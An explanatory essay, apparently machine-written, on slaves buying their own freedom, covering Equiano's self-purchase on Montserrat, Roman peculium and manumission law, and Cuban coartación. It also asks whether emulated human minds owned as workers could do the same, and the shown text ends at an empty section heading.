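# Buying one's way out of slavery, and whether emulated workers could do the same

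## What self-purchase is, and what an owned emulation would be

In self-purchase, a slave paid the owner for freedom with money the slave had gathered. Olaudah Equiano did this on the Caribbean island of Montserrat in July 1766. He paid his owner, a merchant named Robert King, forty pounds sterling, and before night he had a signed deed that made him free. *The Interesting Narrative of the Life of Olaudah Equiano*, which he published in 1789, describes how he raised the money and how the bargain nearly failed.

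King had bought Equiano in May 1763, also for £40, according to Broadview Press' *Olaudah Equiano* (2021). Equiano went to sea on one of King's trading sloops under a captain named Thomas Farmer and began to trade for himself with a coin worth three pence. He bought a glass tumbler on the Dutch island of St Eustatius, sold it on Montserrat for sixpence, and bought two more on the next trip. In 1765 King heard that Equiano meant to run away at Philadelphia. King threatened to sell him, saying he could get a hundred guineas (£105) for him any day, but changed his mind after Farmer vouched for Equiano. As Equiano tells it, King then promised him his freedom for £40, the price he had paid, and gave him sugar and rum on credit to trade with.

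By July 1766 Equiano had about £47. Farmer chose a morning when he could be there too, and Equiano went to King at breakfast with the money. King "began to recoil". He asked where it came from and said he would not have made the promise if he had expected Equiano to get the money so soon. Farmer clapped King on the back and argued that he had drawn good interest on his forty pounds and was now getting the principal back. Farmer added that Equiano had earned King more than a hundred pounds a year and would not leave him. King took the money. The deed is dated 10 July and gives the price as seventy pounds in the island's currency. The registrar recorded it the next day. Equiano stayed on King's ship as a paid sailor at 36 shillings a month.

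Broadview Press treats this part of Equiano's life as undisputed. The words spoken at breakfast are less certain, because he was recalling them 23 years later.

### Freeing one person

Manumission is an owner's release of an individual slave. The owner could grant it as a gift, in a will, or on a condition such as further years of service. Self-purchase is manumission that the slave pays for with money she has gathered.

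Abolition ends slavery in law for everyone in a territory, whether or not the owners agree, while manumission frees one person and leaves slavery legal. The law of Montserrat did not change when King signed the deed, and he could have spent the forty pounds on another slave. Equiano earned the money for his freedom on voyages that were part of the slave trade. On one of the last, in 1766, the sloop carried a cargo of slaves from St Eustatius to Georgia, while Equiano sold his own goods along the way.

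A slave's earnings generally belonged in law to the owner, so a slave who bought herself was paying him with his own money. Roman law called such a fund the *peculium*, which the slave managed while the owner kept legal title. On that view, King could have taken the £47 and kept Equiano as well. Farmer's talk of interest and principal let King think of the payment as the return of a loan, but it put him under no obligation. Self-purchase could work only where something kept the owner from using his full rights over the money. In Equiano's case that was King's sense of honour, and a friend was there to appeal to it.

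### Four requirements

Self-purchase needs four things to work: a fund the owner leaves alone, a price he cannot raise, a promise he must keep, and proof of the new status. Equiano's book is useful on all four because he also describes people on the same islands who lacked at least one.

A slave saving to buy her freedom needed an owner who would leave her savings alone. Some owners hired their slaves out by the day and beat them when they asked for their share of the pay. She also needed the owner, or some official, to defend her property against other people, because she had no standing to defend it herself. Equiano knew a slave on Montserrat who had saved enough from work on ships to have a white man secretly buy him a boat. The island's governor wanted a boat to carry his sugar, learned that this one belonged to a slave, and seized it without payment. When the man complained to his master,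 the master cursed him and demanded to know how any slave of his dared to have a boat. Equiano had the same problem as a trader. A white customer in Charlestown took a large cask of rum from him and for some time would not pay, and Equiano had no means of making him.

**The price.** King asked Equiano for £40 when other buyers were offering £105. Equiano's savings would have covered less than half of the market price. A slave who could earn her price was likely to be skilled and reliable, which also raised what other buyers would pay for her, so the market price could rise faster than her savings. Equiano's case is imperfect evidence of such a rise, because the captain who arranged his sale to King in 1763 said even then that he could get a great deal more for him elsewhere. But the case does show how far below the market price an owner could choose to sell.

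**The promise.** King had given his word in front of one witness, and Equiano mentions no court that would have enforced it. In Spanish Louisiana, by contrast, a slave could use *coartación*, a procedure that fixed the price of her freedom and let her pay it over time. If owner and slave could not agree on a price, a judge had appraisers set one that bound them both, and an owner who took the full price and then refused to free the slave could be taken to court, according to 64 Parishes' *Coartación*. Slave societies differed most visibly on this requirement of the four, because it depends on whether a slave could bring a claim against her owner at all.

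**The proof.** A free sailor of mixed race named Joseph Clipson worked on the same sloop as Equiano. One day a captain from Bermuda came aboard and claimed him as a runaway. Clipson showed a certificate that he had been born free on St Kitts, and most of the people on board knew he was free. The captain's men took him anyway, promised him a hearing before the magistrates, and carried him off the next day without one. Equiano adds that West Indian courts did not admit the evidence of free black people, so nobody was obliged to read a certificate like Clipson's. Equiano's own deed was in a public register, which gave him better but still limited protection. In August 1766, a month after he bought his freedom, he fought with a slave in Savannah who had struck him, and the slave's owner came to the ship to have him flogged round the town. Equiano hid for five days. Everyone involved could have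 found out that he was free, but in Georgia there was, in his words, "little or no law for a free negro".

### What an emulation is

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would create a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the thing it models, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

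Researchers first record a living brain's activity so that they can later check the model against the recording. Scanning comes after death and destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and at how many points.

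A map of a brain's wiring does not compute anything until someone adds rules for how each neuron behaves. In a fruit fly model that Philip Shiu and others in Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley published in 2024, each neuron collects incoming current, leaks some of it, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and resets. When the researchers switched on the neurons that sense sugar, activity spread in a few steps to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as a real fly does when it touches something sweet. Tests on live flies confirmed some of the model's other predictions and contradicted others. After the start-up Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explained which parts of such a model come from measurement. The wiring and the number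 of contacts are measured, but the modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

Running a finished emulation would mean letting a computer work through the model moment by moment, feeding it sights and sounds and turning its output into speech or movement, in a virtual body or a robot. At any moment the emulation would consist of data, and whoever controlled the computer could treat it as data. A few terms follow from this:

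- A *copy* is one running instance of an emulation. Two copies share a past up to the moment they split, and after that each has experiences the other lacks.
- A *stored state* is a saved record of an emulation at one moment, from which an operator can start new copies.
- A *restart* means running an emulation again from an earlier stored state, so that everything since is lost to her. If an operator saved an emulation on Monday and restarted her from that record on Friday, she would know nothing of the week's work or of what anyone had paid her for it.

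### Where the science stands

Nobody has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that maps of every connection exist only for small animals, chiefly a roundworm with 302 neurons and the fruit fly with about 139,000. A human brain has about 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail measures about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Computing power is no longer the main difficulty. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed, taking some ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, so the network was the size of a human brain but did not model any particular person's. A full wiring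 map would not be enough either. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the behaviour of a connection depends on molecules that ordinary wiring maps leave out, and that no one has yet collected the paired measurements of structure and activity needed to learn how the two are related.

The Asimov Press essay, by a contributor to the 2025 report, calls a human emulation "likely in the next few decades". *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, gives a much more doubtful forecast, citing the poor record of past projects and the limits of scanning and hardware. It leaves open whether anyone will ever make a human emulation.

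Whether an emulation would be conscious is also disputed, and progress in scanning will not settle the question. Zanichelli and colleagues set it aside, and Asimov Press concedes that nobody yet understands how the firing of neurons relates to consciousness. The answer matters less to the economics of self-purchase than one might expect, because an emulation that behaved like its original could bargain, save and complain of a broken promise whether or not it felt anything. But it matters a great deal to whether freedom would be worth having for the emulation's own sake.

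### An economy of copied workers

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives the most detailed account of what emulations, which he calls "ems", might do for a living. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that emulation has become cheap and applies standard economics. A firm trains one em for a job and copies her as many times as it has places to fill. Competition among so many able workers pushes wages down towards the running cost, which is the yearly cost of hardware, power and access for one copy. Most ems in this scenario are short-lived copies that end when a task is done.

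Hanson does not say who owns ems. He notes that many legal regimes could govern their creation, and most of his argument requires only that people usually create ems for jobs worth a few times the cost of the hardware. He says slavery is possible, but that low wages "remove most profits from slave ownership". This claim concerns only how much an owner would gain. It leaves open the legal status of ems and the disputed question of whether owners would enslave them anyway. He also expects most ems to fear the theft of their minds, partly because a stolen copy could be enslaved, so even a society that recognised ems as free would have to deal with people who held stolen copies. The law could assign a stored state to the person it was made from, to the company that paid for the scan, or to whoever has the file, and the technology does not determine which.

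If an emulation had an owner, he would have powers that King did not have. King was surprised at breakfast by how much money Equiano had, because Equiano had earned it in small sales on other islands, out of his sight. An emulation's owner could run the machine on which she worked and kept her accounts, and could check them whenever he liked. If he regretted a promise, as King did, he could restart her from a state he had saved before making it.

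## Rome: the slave's fund and the owner's grant of freedom

A Roman slave who bought her freedom often paid for it from her *peculium*, a fund she managed while her owner kept legal title. The peculium comes up in more than a thousand fragments of the Digest, the collection of Roman jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian published in 533.

### The peculium

An owner created a peculium by leaving some property with a slave and accounting for it separately from his own. The slave might begin with an allowance, a few animals or whatever remained of her wages after she had paid the owner his share, and add to it by trading or lending. The jurist Ulpian, writing in the early third century, said it could contain goods, land, debts that other people owed, and other slaves together with their own peculia. *The Practice of Manumission through Negotiated Conditions in Imperial Rome* (Koops, 2020)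 gives examples ranging from slaves who had only their clothes to a masseur named Arphocras, who spent 255 denarii (the standard silver coin) on his burial place.

Slaves held other slaves often enough for the Romans to have a word, *vicarius*, for a slave in another slave's fund, or *peculium*. A slave could have a vicarius do her work, hire him out, or hand him to her owner in exchange for her freedom. But the jurists ruled that a slave was never part of her own peculium, so she could not sell herself to a friend or a kinder owner.

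Owners had practical reasons to allow this. A slave with a stake in her work needed less watching, and she probably spent some of the fund on her own upkeep. In *Peculium, freedom, citizenship*, Roth (2010) quotes the historian Keith Bradley's view that for many slaves the peculium paid for basic needs and was not a bonus. If he is right, many of these funds were too small ever to buy anyone's freedom.

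The owner could take the peculium back whenever he liked, but custom discouraged this, and he often did not know how much it held. Slaves banked money, lent it out and sent goods abroad, and Koops thinks many hid some of their savings altogether. Savings were safest where the owner could not see them, as were Equiano's earnings on other islands.

An owner's accounts could decide who was entitled to the money a slave had paid toward his freedom. Alfenus, a jurist of the first century BC, considered a slave who had agreed to buy his freedom and had paid part of the price by the time his owner died. The owner's will freed him anyway, and he wanted his money back. Alfenus answered that he could reclaim the payments if the owner had kept them apart in his accounts as part of the peculium, but not if the owner had entered them as his own.

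### How an owner freed a slave

Roman law recognised three formal kinds of manumission. An owner could take the slave before a magistrate, who released her in a ceremony with a rod. He could have her entered in the census lists, or he could free her in his will. He could also free her informally, by announcing it in front of friends or by writing her a letter.

A slave who was formally freed could become a Roman citizen. Under the Republic, a slave whose owner had freed her informally remained a slave in law. By the Republic's last years the praetor, a magistrate, would protect her if her owner tried to put her back to work, but the owner still owned everything she possessed. The state taxed manumission at 5 percent of the slave's market value.

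Whether a freed slave kept her peculium depended on whether her owner freed her during his lifetime or by will. Several emperors ruled that she kept the fund if a living owner freed her without mentioning it. If he freed her by will, the fund stayed with his heirs unless he had left it to her. This gift did not always have to be explicit, because judges could infer it from the will's other terms.

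### Conditions and prices

In AD 142 a cavalryman named Antonius Silvanus made his will at his legion's winter camp in Alexandria. The will freed his slave Cronion on condition that he had handled everything properly and handed it over to the heir. Koops compares the clause with similar ones in the Digest and reads it as a settling of accounts, though an earlier historian took it for a reward for faithful service. Cronion probably kept the books, and without his help the heir could not know what the estate contained. The promise of freedom gave him a strong reason to tell the truth.

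In such cases, the jurists expected the slave's money and the owner's to have become mixed up, and they let the slave cover a shortfall from his peculium. If part of the balance was too unclear to work out, he could give security for it. One jurist remarked that otherwise hardly any slave in that position would ever become free.

Grants of freedom in the legal sources normally came with conditions. Koops counts 190 fragments of the Digest in which the slave had to pay a price, 101 in which the slave owed labour after release, 87 that set a term of service or an age, and 66 that required the slave to present accounts. Only 45 concern a release with no condition. Koops acknowledges that these numbers exaggerate how often owners set terms, because an unconditional grant gave lawyers little to argue about. They do show that buying freedom was familiar enough to produce a large body of law.

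There is little evidence of the prices paid for freedom. Jurists who needed a figure generally used the slave's market value, and the prices in the few documents from Roman Egypt are close to that or somewhat higher. In 221 an owner freed a woman named Helena, aged 34, for 2,200 drachmae. Koops lists the same price for a fourteen-year-old slave in the same year. At the high end, a doctor recorded in an inscription that he had paid 50,000 sesterces, or 12,500 denarii, for his freedom.

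In 301 the emperor Diocletian issued an edict that set maximum prices for slaves and maximum wages for workers, so the two can be compared. An unskilled man between 16 and 40 could cost up to 30,000 denarii, and an unskilled labourer could earn 20 to 25 denarii a day. At 250 working days a year, the price came to between 4.8 and 6 years' wages. A skilled slave could cost twice as much, but skilled workers could earn 50 to 75 denarii a day, so on these official figures, at least, training did not make freedom harder to buy.

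Koops concludes from this and similar comparisons that slaves could usually meet the price of freedom in years rather than decades. That holds only for slaves who kept most of what they earned, and no ancient source gives the share that owners let them keep. A slave who kept a quarter of an unskilled wage would have needed 19 to 24 years. Cicero once told the senate that hard-working captives usually served less than six years, but he was making a point about how long Rome had lived under Caesar and his successors.

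### When the owner broke his word

A slave could not go to court to enforce a plain agreement with her owner. In reply to one petition, Diocletian wrote that a woman who had agreed to free her slave after a set period did not have to do so. In reply to another, where the owner had already taken the slave's money, he said only that the provincial governor should urge the owner to keep his promise.

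An owner who went back on a bargain took some risk. In AD 61 a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of the city of Rome. According to the historian Tacitus, either Pedanius had refused to free the man after they had agreed a price, or the two were rivals over a lover. Violence was a terrible remedy for the slaves too, because the law called for the death of every slave under the murdered man's roof.

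Koops suggests that this danger helps explain why lawyers worked so hard to find ways of binding the owner. They did this mainly by bringing in someone other than the living owner, either an heir or a buyer.

### The statuliber

An owner could free a slave in his will on a condition, such as that she pay the heir a sum, render accounts or serve for some years. Such a slave was called a *statuliber*, and the arrangement already appears in the Twelve Tables, Rome's first written code of law. The owner could change his will while he lived, but after his death the heir had to accept its terms, and the slave became free as soon as she met the condition.

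A statuliber was a slave freed by will on a condition, such as paying ten gold pieces. The heir could not escape the condition by selling her, because it also bound the buyer. Obstructing her did not help him either. If she tried to raise the money by selling goods from her peculium and the heir stopped the sale, the law treated the condition as met and she was free. Unlike other slaves, a statuliber therefore had a fund that her new owner could not usefully take away.

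A slave's private agreement with her owner did not bind his heir. Koops therefore thinks that many owners agreed terms with a slave, to free her if she met them in the owner's lifetime, and also wrote the terms into the will in case the owner died first. The slave still had to find out what was in the will. If the heirs hid the clause that freed her, she could sue them under a ruling of Marcus Aurelius and Commodus. El Beheiri (2022), in *The Recovery of an Undue Payment by a Manumitted Slave*, discusses a man who paid the heir to meet a condition for his freedom, not knowing that his owner had dropped the condition in a later codicil. The elder Celsus held that the man could not get the money back, but the younger Celsus disagreed.

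### Buying oneself through someone else

A slave whose owner was still alive could use a device called purchase *suis nummis*, "with one's own coins". She found someone she trusted to act as buyer. The buyer paid the owner with money from her fund, the peculium, or with money she had borrowed, and the owner transferred her to the buyer. The buyer became her legal owner only in order to free her. If he refused, she could go to court and claim her freedom.

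Her right to sue came from a letter that the emperors Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus sent to Urbius Maximus in the 160s. Ulpian discusses the letter in a passage preserved as Digest 40.1.4. He admits that the name of the device makes no sense in strict law, because a slave has no coins of her own, but says one had to accept it "with closed eyes" so long as the money was not the buyer's. Kincl (1973), in *Servus suis nummis emptus*, argues that slaves were probably buying themselves out under the Republic, long before the law recognised the practice. It then depended entirely on the owner's consent and conflicted with the civil law's principles about slaves.

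The emperors' letter helped only after the owner had agreed to sell. Ulpian wrote that an owner did not have to sell to a buyer his slave had arranged. Roman courts gave judgment in money, so a slave's friend might instead sue to have him declared free, lose on purpose, and pay damages rather than return him. But the jurist Papinian wrote that an owner who won such a case could refuse the money and take the slave home.

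Other rules protected slaves who were sold or bequeathed on the understanding that the new owner would free them. From AD 103, the praetor could declare a slave free if someone who had promised under a will to free the slave failed to do so and stayed away from court. From about 178, a slave became free automatically if the buyer broke a term of the sale requiring him to free the slave. One beneficiary was Firmia, who was sold at the age of seven on condition that she would be free at 25.

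### The Augustan laws and the Junian Latins

Laws passed under Augustus and perhaps his successor made freedom easier to obtain than citizenship. The lex Fufia Caninia of 2 BC limited how many slaves an owner could free by will, but the jurist Gaius noted that a living owner could still free his whole household. The lex Aelia Sentia of AD 4 required slaves to be at least 30 when freed to become citizens, with exceptions for relatives and for women whom their owners meant to marry. A gravestone from Smyrna commemorates a man named Ericthonius, who died at 28, two years before the age at which he "ought to be" free. He may have had an agreement with his owner, or his family may have expected him to be freed at 30.

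Gaius listed three requirements for a freed slave to become a citizen. The slave had to be over 30, the owner had to have full title under Roman civil law, and the manumission had to be formal. A slave freed without meeting all three became a Junian Latin. The lex Iunia created this status, probably in 17 BC but possibly in AD 19, and Justinian abolished it in 531.

A Junian Latin was free and could own property, make contracts and go to court. But she could not make a will, and when she died her former owner took everything she had, leaving nothing for her children. Gaius explained that the law treated her estate "in a certain sense" as a slave's peculium.

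A slave freed informally could still become a citizen later. The simplest way was for the former owner to free the person again formally. A man could qualify by serving in the watch at Rome, and men and women could both qualify through public services such as building a house there or milling grain for the city for three years. A couple could also qualify by presenting a child who had reached its first birthday. Lucius Venidius Ennychus of Herculaneum used this last route, which took him more than twenty years.

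### What a freed slave still owed

The former owner became the freed slave's patron. Mouritsen, in *The Freedman in the Roman World*, describes his authority after manumission as "redefined rather than discontinued". A freed slave owed him respect, which among other things prevented her from bringing certain kinds of lawsuit against him. He might also have a claim to days of labour and to part of her estate. His rights depended on how she had become free, and Koops sets them out for slaves who became citizens:

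| How she became free | Days of labour | Share of her estate | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a living owner, without payment | Yes, if she had promised them | Yes | Yes |
| By a living owner, for an agreed price | No | Yes | Yes |
| Through a third party, with her own money | No | No | No |
| By will | No | Yes, to the owner's family | In part |

An owner who had accepted money for a slave's freedom could not also demand labour from her after her release, at least from the time of the emperor Hadrian. Koops compares labour owed after release to a loan, since a slave without savings could take her freedom first and work off the price afterwards.

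The patron's claim to his freedman's estate was worth more. If a freedman died without a will or children, his patron inherited everything. If he left a will in favour of someone outside the family, the patron could still take half. For estates of 100,000 sesterces or more, the lex Papia Poppaea of AD 9 gave the patron a share even when the freedman's children inherited: half if there was one child and a third if there were two. The patron received nothing only if three children survived, and a man who had spent his youth in slavery might easily have fewer. Freedwomen had even less control over their estates, since most needed the patron's consent to make a will.

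These claims make purchase *suis nummis* somewhat puzzling. The seller did not become patron, because he had not freed the slave, and the buyer had made no sacrifice that would entitle him to an inheritance. The seller would have done better to free the slave himself for the same price. Koops thinks the owners who agreed had little choice, because their slaves had hidden money and would produce it only in return for a clean break from them. He infers this from the existence of the device, which other historians have regarded as an anomaly. His explanation can have applied only to a few very well-placed slaves.

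### Whether the money also bought citizenship

Roth agrees with other historians that slaves commonly bought their freedom. She disputes that they usually kept their whole peculium, the fund they had saved, and that they usually became Roman citizens when freed. Historians have often told a more hopeful story, in which freed slaves left with both.

The hopeful view of the slave's fund, or *peculium*, goes back to W. W. Buckland's *The Roman Law of Slavery* (1908). The book states that a slave freed by a living owner kept her *peculium* unless he expressly withheld it. Buckland relied mainly on two imperial replies to petitioners. Later historians took the rule to mean that the fund was part of the owner's gift.

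Roth finds a commercial explanation for the owner's silence. She starts from a case in Ulpian where a will freed a slave if he rendered his accounts and paid the heirs a hundred. The will did not mention his peculium, but the emperors ruled that he could keep it, because the owner must have expected the hundred to come out of it. By naming a price, the owner had shown how much of the fund he wanted, and the slave could keep the rest without an explicit grant. Roth argues that living owners routinely did the same. She imagines a slave called Stichus whose peculium consists of two cows, his partner Vicaria and 100 sesterces. On the usual reading of Buckland, Stichus leaves with all of it, but on Roth's reading he pays his owner the 100 sesterces and leaves with Vicaria and the cows.

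Buckland's rule never excluded a price, so the two readings disagree only about what normally happened. Three records survive, including Helena's, of owners in Egypt who freed slaves in front of friends. All three give a price, which supports Roth. Papinian's explanation of the rule is a difficulty for her. He said that nobody could read "silent generosity" into the conduct of a dead owner, which suggests that people did read it into the conduct of a living one. Roth thinks that Papinian may have started the misunderstanding. But he had probably served as the emperor's secretary for petitions, and may have drafted the earlier of the two replies himself, so he was well placed to know what it meant. The rule alone does not prove that most slaves paid, but the papyri and the many price cases in the Digest are better evidence that a good number did.

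Roth argues that owners preferred to free slaves informally, which made them Junian Latins rather than citizens, and that many slaves therefore had to pay twice, once for freedom and once for citizenship. An owner who freed a slave informally could take a price from her and keep his claim to everything she later earned. He could also use her in business with less risk, because creditors could pursue an owner over debts that his slave ran up in trade, but could not pursue a former owner over the debts of a Junian Latin. If she then wanted to become a citizen, she needed his help again, and he could charge for it. Roth rejects the common belief that almost every slave freed by a Roman became a citizen.

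Owners stood to gain from such an arrangement. Koops, too, thinks informal manumission was probably frequent and that a second manumission gave owners another chance to extract something. But evidence of the second payment is missing. Roth cites no document that records one and argues instead from how the first release worked. Gravestones don't help much, because Junian Latins could use the same three-part names as citizens. Formal manumission also seems to have been easy enough for owners who wanted it. Gaius wrote that owners could free slaves over 30 at any time, and Koops believes officials applied the formal requirements leniently above that age. Roth herself says we probably cannot know how many slaves ended up on either path.

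The form of release could matter as much to a slave as the price. If she paid her owner and he freed her before a magistrate, she became a citizen and he became her patron, with a claim on her estate that children could reduce. An owner who instead freed her in front of his friends, for the same sum, would inherit everything she had earned since her release.

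## Coartación: a fixed price paid in instalments

From 1842, an owner in Cuba had to accept fifty pesos from a slave as a first payment on her freedom, whereas a Roman slave could not hold a living owner to a bargain about hers. Buying freedom by instalments was called *coartación*, and slaves in Spanish Louisiana also used it. The name comes from a verb meaning to limit, because the payment limited what the owner could do with the slave. A slave who had made the first payment was called a *coartada*, or a *coartado* if a man, and she remained a slave until she had paid the rest.

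### One woman's purchase

Valentina Travieso was 24 when she took 50 pesos to a síndico in Havana and asked for coartación. The síndico was the town official who represented slaves in claims against their owners. Varella (2011), in *El canal administrativo de los conflictos entre esclavos y amos*, reconstructs the case from a government file of the mid-1860s.

Valentina's owner was Miguel Vieta, a dentist who sold false teeth and hired out slaves. He had bought her about two years earlier for 600 pesos, and he was her third owner in three years. She worked for hire and brought him 17 pesos a month. According to her complaint, he had not bought her even a pair of shoes in a year.

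Most coartados worked like this, away from the owner's house, and tried to save from what was left of their wages, which was often little. According to the complaint, the best hired woman earned six reales a day. At eight reales to the peso and 24 working days a month, that is 18 pesos a month, one more than Vieta was taking. Some slaves borrowed the first payment or won it in the lottery.

Appraisers then had to set the full price. They considered a slave's age, health and appearance, and what the owner had spent on teaching her a trade. Valentina said she had consumption, but a doctor connected with Vieta's household examined her and found only an extremely weak constitution. Vieta asked for 1,300 pesos, and the appraisers settled on 950. Valentina's 50 pesos left 900 to pay.

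The valuation also affected what she owed Vieta from her wages in the meantime. The figures in the file imply a rate of one real a day for every 100 pesos still unpaid. On 900 pesos that was nine reales a day, or 27 pesos a month. Vieta wanted 28.5, the same rate applied to 950 pesos, as if she had paid him nothing. Both sums were far more than the 18 pesos the best-paid woman could earn. Varella likens the owner's share of the wages to interest, at a rate well above the ordinary one. At 27 pesos a month on 900, it would have come to 36 percent a year, and none of it would have reduced the debt.

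Valentina immediately gave up her coartación. A second síndico, Juan Crespo, then took up the case, and it emerged that both Vieta's appraiser and the one meant to act for Valentina had taken bribes. Valentina's appraiser was a clerk in the first síndico's office and had held up the file to hide this. The authorities annulled the agreement and ordered a new valuation, which came to 650 pesos. If the same daily rate applied, she would have owed six reales a day after her first payment, which was all that the best-paid woman earned.

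She refused this price too and went to court. During the dispute, another doctor certified that she had tuberculosis. After about two years a judge valued her at 50 pesos, the sum she had started with, and ordered Vieta to grant her a deed of freedom. Vieta appealed the order to the Audiencia, the colony's high court.

Valentina's case never reached the later instalments. *A Alforria de Escravos em Havana, 1601-1610* (de la Fuente Garcia, 1990) describes earlier purchases, recorded in Havana notaries' books, that did. In 1597 Luis Lorenzo, a merchant from the Canaries, declared that his slave Juan had paid 103 of the 250 ducats agreed for his freedom, and gave instructions to collect the rest and then draw up the deed. In 1608 another owner acknowledged receiving 102 of 200 ducats from a slave named Diego. These acknowledgements mattered because the owner might die or sell the slave before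 the last payment.

### What the first payment changed

A fixed price gave a slave little protection unless it also bound later owners. In 1608 a Havana man named Antonio Pérez stated in his will that his slave Pedro should go free once he paid 150 ducats, and that anyone who bought Pedro before then should pay no more than that. In 1690 a seventeen-year-old named Juan changed owners four times, each time on condition that the new owner free him once he had paid the remaining 200 pesos.

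It was less clear whether paying part of the price also entitled slaves to part of their own time. A 1789 deed from Puerto Príncipe, now Camagüey, was generous on this point. A priest named Domingo Hurtado owned Joaquín, a man of about 19 worth 400 pesos, and Hurtado's aunt had asked in her will that Joaquín should have his freedom for half his value. Hurtado sold him to a friar for 200 pesos, on terms that kept the buyer from ever raising that figure and let Joaquín work half the time for himself. A contract of 1690 had given the same right to half her labour to a woman who had paid half her price.

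By 1833 José Serapio Mojarrieta, a lawyer who wrote a manual for síndicos, was objecting to this reading. He complained that síndicos were demanding half the week for slaves who had paid half their price, out of what he called "misunderstood equity". The daily charge in Valentina's case dealt with the same problem differently. Her payment should have reduced what she owed for each day she worked, though it bought her no free days.

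A child born to a coartada while she was still paying did not inherit her position. The child was an ordinary slave, whom the owner could sell at any price. Paying did make the mother's eventual freedom more secure. Varella notes that the law allowed the re-enslavement of someone whose owner had freed her as a favour, but not of someone who had paid.

### How a custom became a right

De la Fuente Garcia found coartación in wide use in Havana from the last years of the sixteenth century. Historians used to date it to the middle of the eighteenth century and to a royal decree of 1768. In 1673 the Crown told its officials to let the royal slaves at El Cobre, in eastern Cuba, buy their freedom, in instalments if necessary. A Spanish dictionary of 1729 had an entry for the verb *coartar*.

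None of this obliged an owner to begin coartación. The *Siete Partidas*, the thirteenth-century Castilian code that colonial courts still applied, recognised self-purchase but left it largely to the owner's consent. Slaves pressed for more, and in 1688 those who worked for hire in Havana asked the governor to lower the daily sums that owners charged them. Havana had at least 24 appeals over a slave's freedom between 1668 and 1698, and owners brought 14 of them because the slave had won in the lower court. In 1813 María del Carmen, a 25-year-old African woman with four earlier owners, went to court because she had been sold for more than her fixed price.

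The historian Alejandro de la Fuente argues that claims like these gave concrete meaning to abstract legal rights. Amores Carredano (2009), in *Justicia y esclavitud*, objects that slaves could make claims only because Castilian law let them. Both are partly right. The code did allow a slave to ask a court for her freedom, and without that María del Carmen could have done nothing. But the duty to accept a first payment grew out of two centuries of contracts and lawsuits, not out of the code.

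Custom also differed from place to place. Chira's *Patchwork Freedoms* (2022) traces the custom in eastern Cuba, where coartación began as a right based on need, like access to land for subsistence. By the 1830s some slaves there were claiming it as something they had earned.

Cuba's captain general, Gerónimo Valdés, put the right into writing in November 1842. Article 34 of his regulations barred owners from refusing coartación to a slave who offered at least 50 pesos towards her price. Article 35 held later buyers to the fixed price, and article 36 denied the benefit to the children of coartadas. Article 37 required an owner to free any slave who produced her full price in lawfully obtained money. If the owner and slave could not agree on that price, the owner named one appraiser, the síndico named another for the slave, and a judge chose a third if the appraisers disagreed. Brazil had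 no comparable statute until 1871.

### Looking for another owner

A coartado could also ask to change owners. Cubans called this asking for *papel*, the written permission a slave needed to find a buyer. The buyer paid the fixed price, less what the slave had already paid, and the coartación continued under the new owner.

This mattered because the owner controlled a slave's chances of earning. One owner might let her hire herself out in Havana, while another might send her to a sugar estate where she would earn almost no money. Varella writes that a slave who chose an owner was also choosing how to approach freedom.

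The 1842 regulations let an owner add the sales tax and the cost of the deed to the price if a coartado insisted on a sale without good reason or provoked one by bad conduct. A slave who changed owners for better wages might therefore owe more than before.

Clemencia, a 13-year-old coartada in the Matanzas region, found herself a new owner while the heirs of her late mistress were settling the estate. The heirs and the executor objected to the sale. The buyer placed her with the local síndico, who refused to give her up and said that he, not the judge, had authority over the matter. The colonial government took his side. The heirs could still have sued the executor over the valuation, but they would have had to pay for the lawsuit.

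Planters disliked the right most, since it let a slave force a sale. Owners in the towns had mixed interests because labour was scarce, many of them lived by hiring slaves out, and transfers helped move workers to where employers wanted them. Owners therefore worked to narrow the right without abolishing it, and in time coartados needed their owner's permission to leave him.

### The síndico

The síndico had many duties besides helping slaves, including taxes, street repairs and the price of bread. The Crown named him protector of slaves in a code of 1789, but slaveholders in Havana, Caracas and Santo Domingo resisted the code, and the government shelved it in 1804. In Cuba his role had no firm basis in written law until 1842.

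The síndico was white, usually came from a family of planters or merchants, and often owned slaves. Richard Madden, a British official who lived in Havana in the late 1830s, wrote that the síndico was a planter and the slave's owner was his neighbour. The work was unpaid. When a síndico asked for fees in 1837, the authorities let him charge only an owner who had given the slave cause to complain, so he could earn money from a case only by antagonising someone he probably knew.

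Self-interest could also work in the slave's favour. In 1810 a síndico in Guatemala helped a large group of slaves on a sugar estate owned by Dominican friars to demand wages like those of free men. The historian Lowell Gudmundson suspects that the síndico was trying to raise a competitor's costs.

Slaveholders complained that síndicos did too much for slaves. In 1859 the colonial government took away the síndicos' powers in slaves' cases, saying they were going too far. It restored those powers in 1865, after the United States had abolished slavery, but placed the síndicos under the governors. Demand for their help had grown over these years. Havana had one síndico's office in 1851, three in 1858 and four in 1865.

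Both kinds of complaint can be true. In a single case, Valentina dealt with one síndico's office that employed the clerk who took the bribe, and then with another that exposed him. A slave's prospects depended heavily on who was síndico that year, and she had no say in choosing him.

### What freedom cost

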